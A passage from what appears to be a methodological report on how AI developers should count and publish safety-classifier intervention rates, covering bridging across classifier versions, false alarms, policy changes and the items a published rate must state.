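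| **Old classifier does not fire** | 10 | 998,990 | 999,000 |
| **Total** | 150 | 999,850 | 1,000,000 |

Suppose the new classifier fires 180 times in its first live week, again on a million requests. Comparing 180 with the old 1,000 gives an 82% fall, almost entirely caused by the update. The right comparison is with 150, which gives a 20% rise. Even this rise may be due to chance. If firings were independent, the 95% interval for the change would run from a 3% fall to a 49% rise, and clustering would widen it.

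Reviewers should also read the exchanges on which the two classifiers disagree. If 850 of the 860 exchanges that only the old classifier flagged were harmless, the update removed 850 false alarms and added ten misses. Anthropic says it verified that its new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. A bridge with labelled disagreements would quantify that claim.

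Replaying old traffic doesn't show how users would react to the new classifier. Some of the 1,000 old firings may be retries by people whose harmless questions the old classifier had blocked, and who would not have retried under the new one. The developer can avoid this problem by randomly assigning half its users to each classifier for a week or two and comparing the two groups. The assignment has to be by user, because if someone encountered both classifiers in one conversation, their reaction to one would affect how they behaved with the other.

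Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports a comparison close to a bridge. The company sampled cyber-related traffic from Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to pick out sessions that were purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5 did, though more than Opus 5. This is better evidence of fewer false alarms than a before-and-after count would be. But Fable users may make different requests from Opus users, and the language model may have misclassified some sessions.

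A lower block rate is an improvement only if the classifier still catches harmful requests. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on harmful cyber examples, and its classifiers reached the maximum score. Claude Sonnet 5 blocked defensive coding less often than Fable 5.1, but it missed some forbidden requests to find flaws in compiled software. A developer should therefore publish both the block rate and the results on harmful requests when it bridges a series.

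A bridge is harder to build when the model changes at the same time. Part of Fable 5.1's cyber safeguard is a probe, and a probe trained on one model's activations generally won't work on another's. The developer therefore has to run the whole old system, including the old model, on the stored exchanges.

The September release also changed the policy. Fable 5.1 allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but its safeguards still block the same search in compiled software. Even counts by condition are not comparable across a policy change. If 300 of the 5,020 demands in the worked example's week were only for flaws in source code, the count under the new policy would be 4,720. Reviewers can make the counts comparable by labelling one sample under both policies.

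Two reports can describe the same change. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions with the September release, and roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for some users. The 85% is probably the August reduction, since Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Counting it twice (0.15 × 0.15) would then wrongly give a 98% fall in biology fallbacks since June. The 60% covers only some users, so it can't be applied to the total.

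Deployers usually can't run a provider's old classifier, and they may not know when it changed. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade one day but got a normal answer on a later day. The cause could have been a new classifier version or something else in the conversation. Anthropic's classifiers also check memory, files and search results that the model reads, and the company considers signals about how much it trusts an account.

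A deployer can watch for unannounced changes by sending the same few hundred harmless prompts every day, from the same account and with no other content. If the number of refusals jumps overnight, the provider has probably changed something, and the deployer should start a new series. This test can't replace a bridge, because the prompts are not a sample of real traffic.

### What a published rate must state

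Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives a launch rate of less than 5% of sessions. To compare it with another rate, a reader would also need to know how long a session is, which weeks the data cover, and how many of the triggers were false alarms. The rate refers to safeguards that send a query to Opus 4.8, so it appears to leave out the interventions that were still hidden at launch.

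Seven items are enough to make a rate interpretable. The right-hand column gives example entries for the worked week:

| Item | What the developer should state | Entry for the worked week |
|---|---|---|
| **Definition** | What counts as a demand, and under which policy | A forbidden request by a user, or a forbidden act that the model starts unasked, under policy version 4 |
| **Exclusions** | What the developer left out, with the number of each | Planned tests, commercial blocks and false alarms |
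| **De-duplication rule** | How firings and requests become one demand | One demand per conversation |
| **Denominator** | The unit, the period and the products | 50,000 accounts that sent at least one screened request in seven days, chat only |
| **Detector error** | The margin on estimated refusals, and the number of labels | 9,000 refusals, plus or minus 900, from 6,000 labelled replies |
| **Versions** | The model, classifiers and fallback model, with the dates of any changes | Input and output classifiers version 7, no changes during the week |
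| **Interval** | The level, and the unit of clustering | Plus or minus 800 demands at 95%, clustered by user |

The headline could then be "about 100 demands per 1,000 active users in the week (95% interval 84 to 116)". Writing 100.4 would imply more precision than the count has. The developer should publish the 5,020 demands and all five denominators beside this rate, so readers can calculate the other rates. It should also give the 20 known failures separately, with a note that users reported them and that the true number is probably higher.

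The developer also needs to close each week's count after the same number of days, such as 30, so that the weeks are comparable. Otherwise, weeks that have had more time for review will tend to look worse. A reviewer may also find a miss in November from a September conversation, which would raise the September figure after publication. The developer can publish misses found after the cutoff as a revision.

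Publishing a version number, a date and a counting rule would tell attackers very little about how to get past a classifier. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a change in the rate comes from a change in use or a change in the safeguards. Exact thresholds and miss rates for narrow subjects could show attackers where to concentrate, so a developer can reasonably give those only to an auditor.
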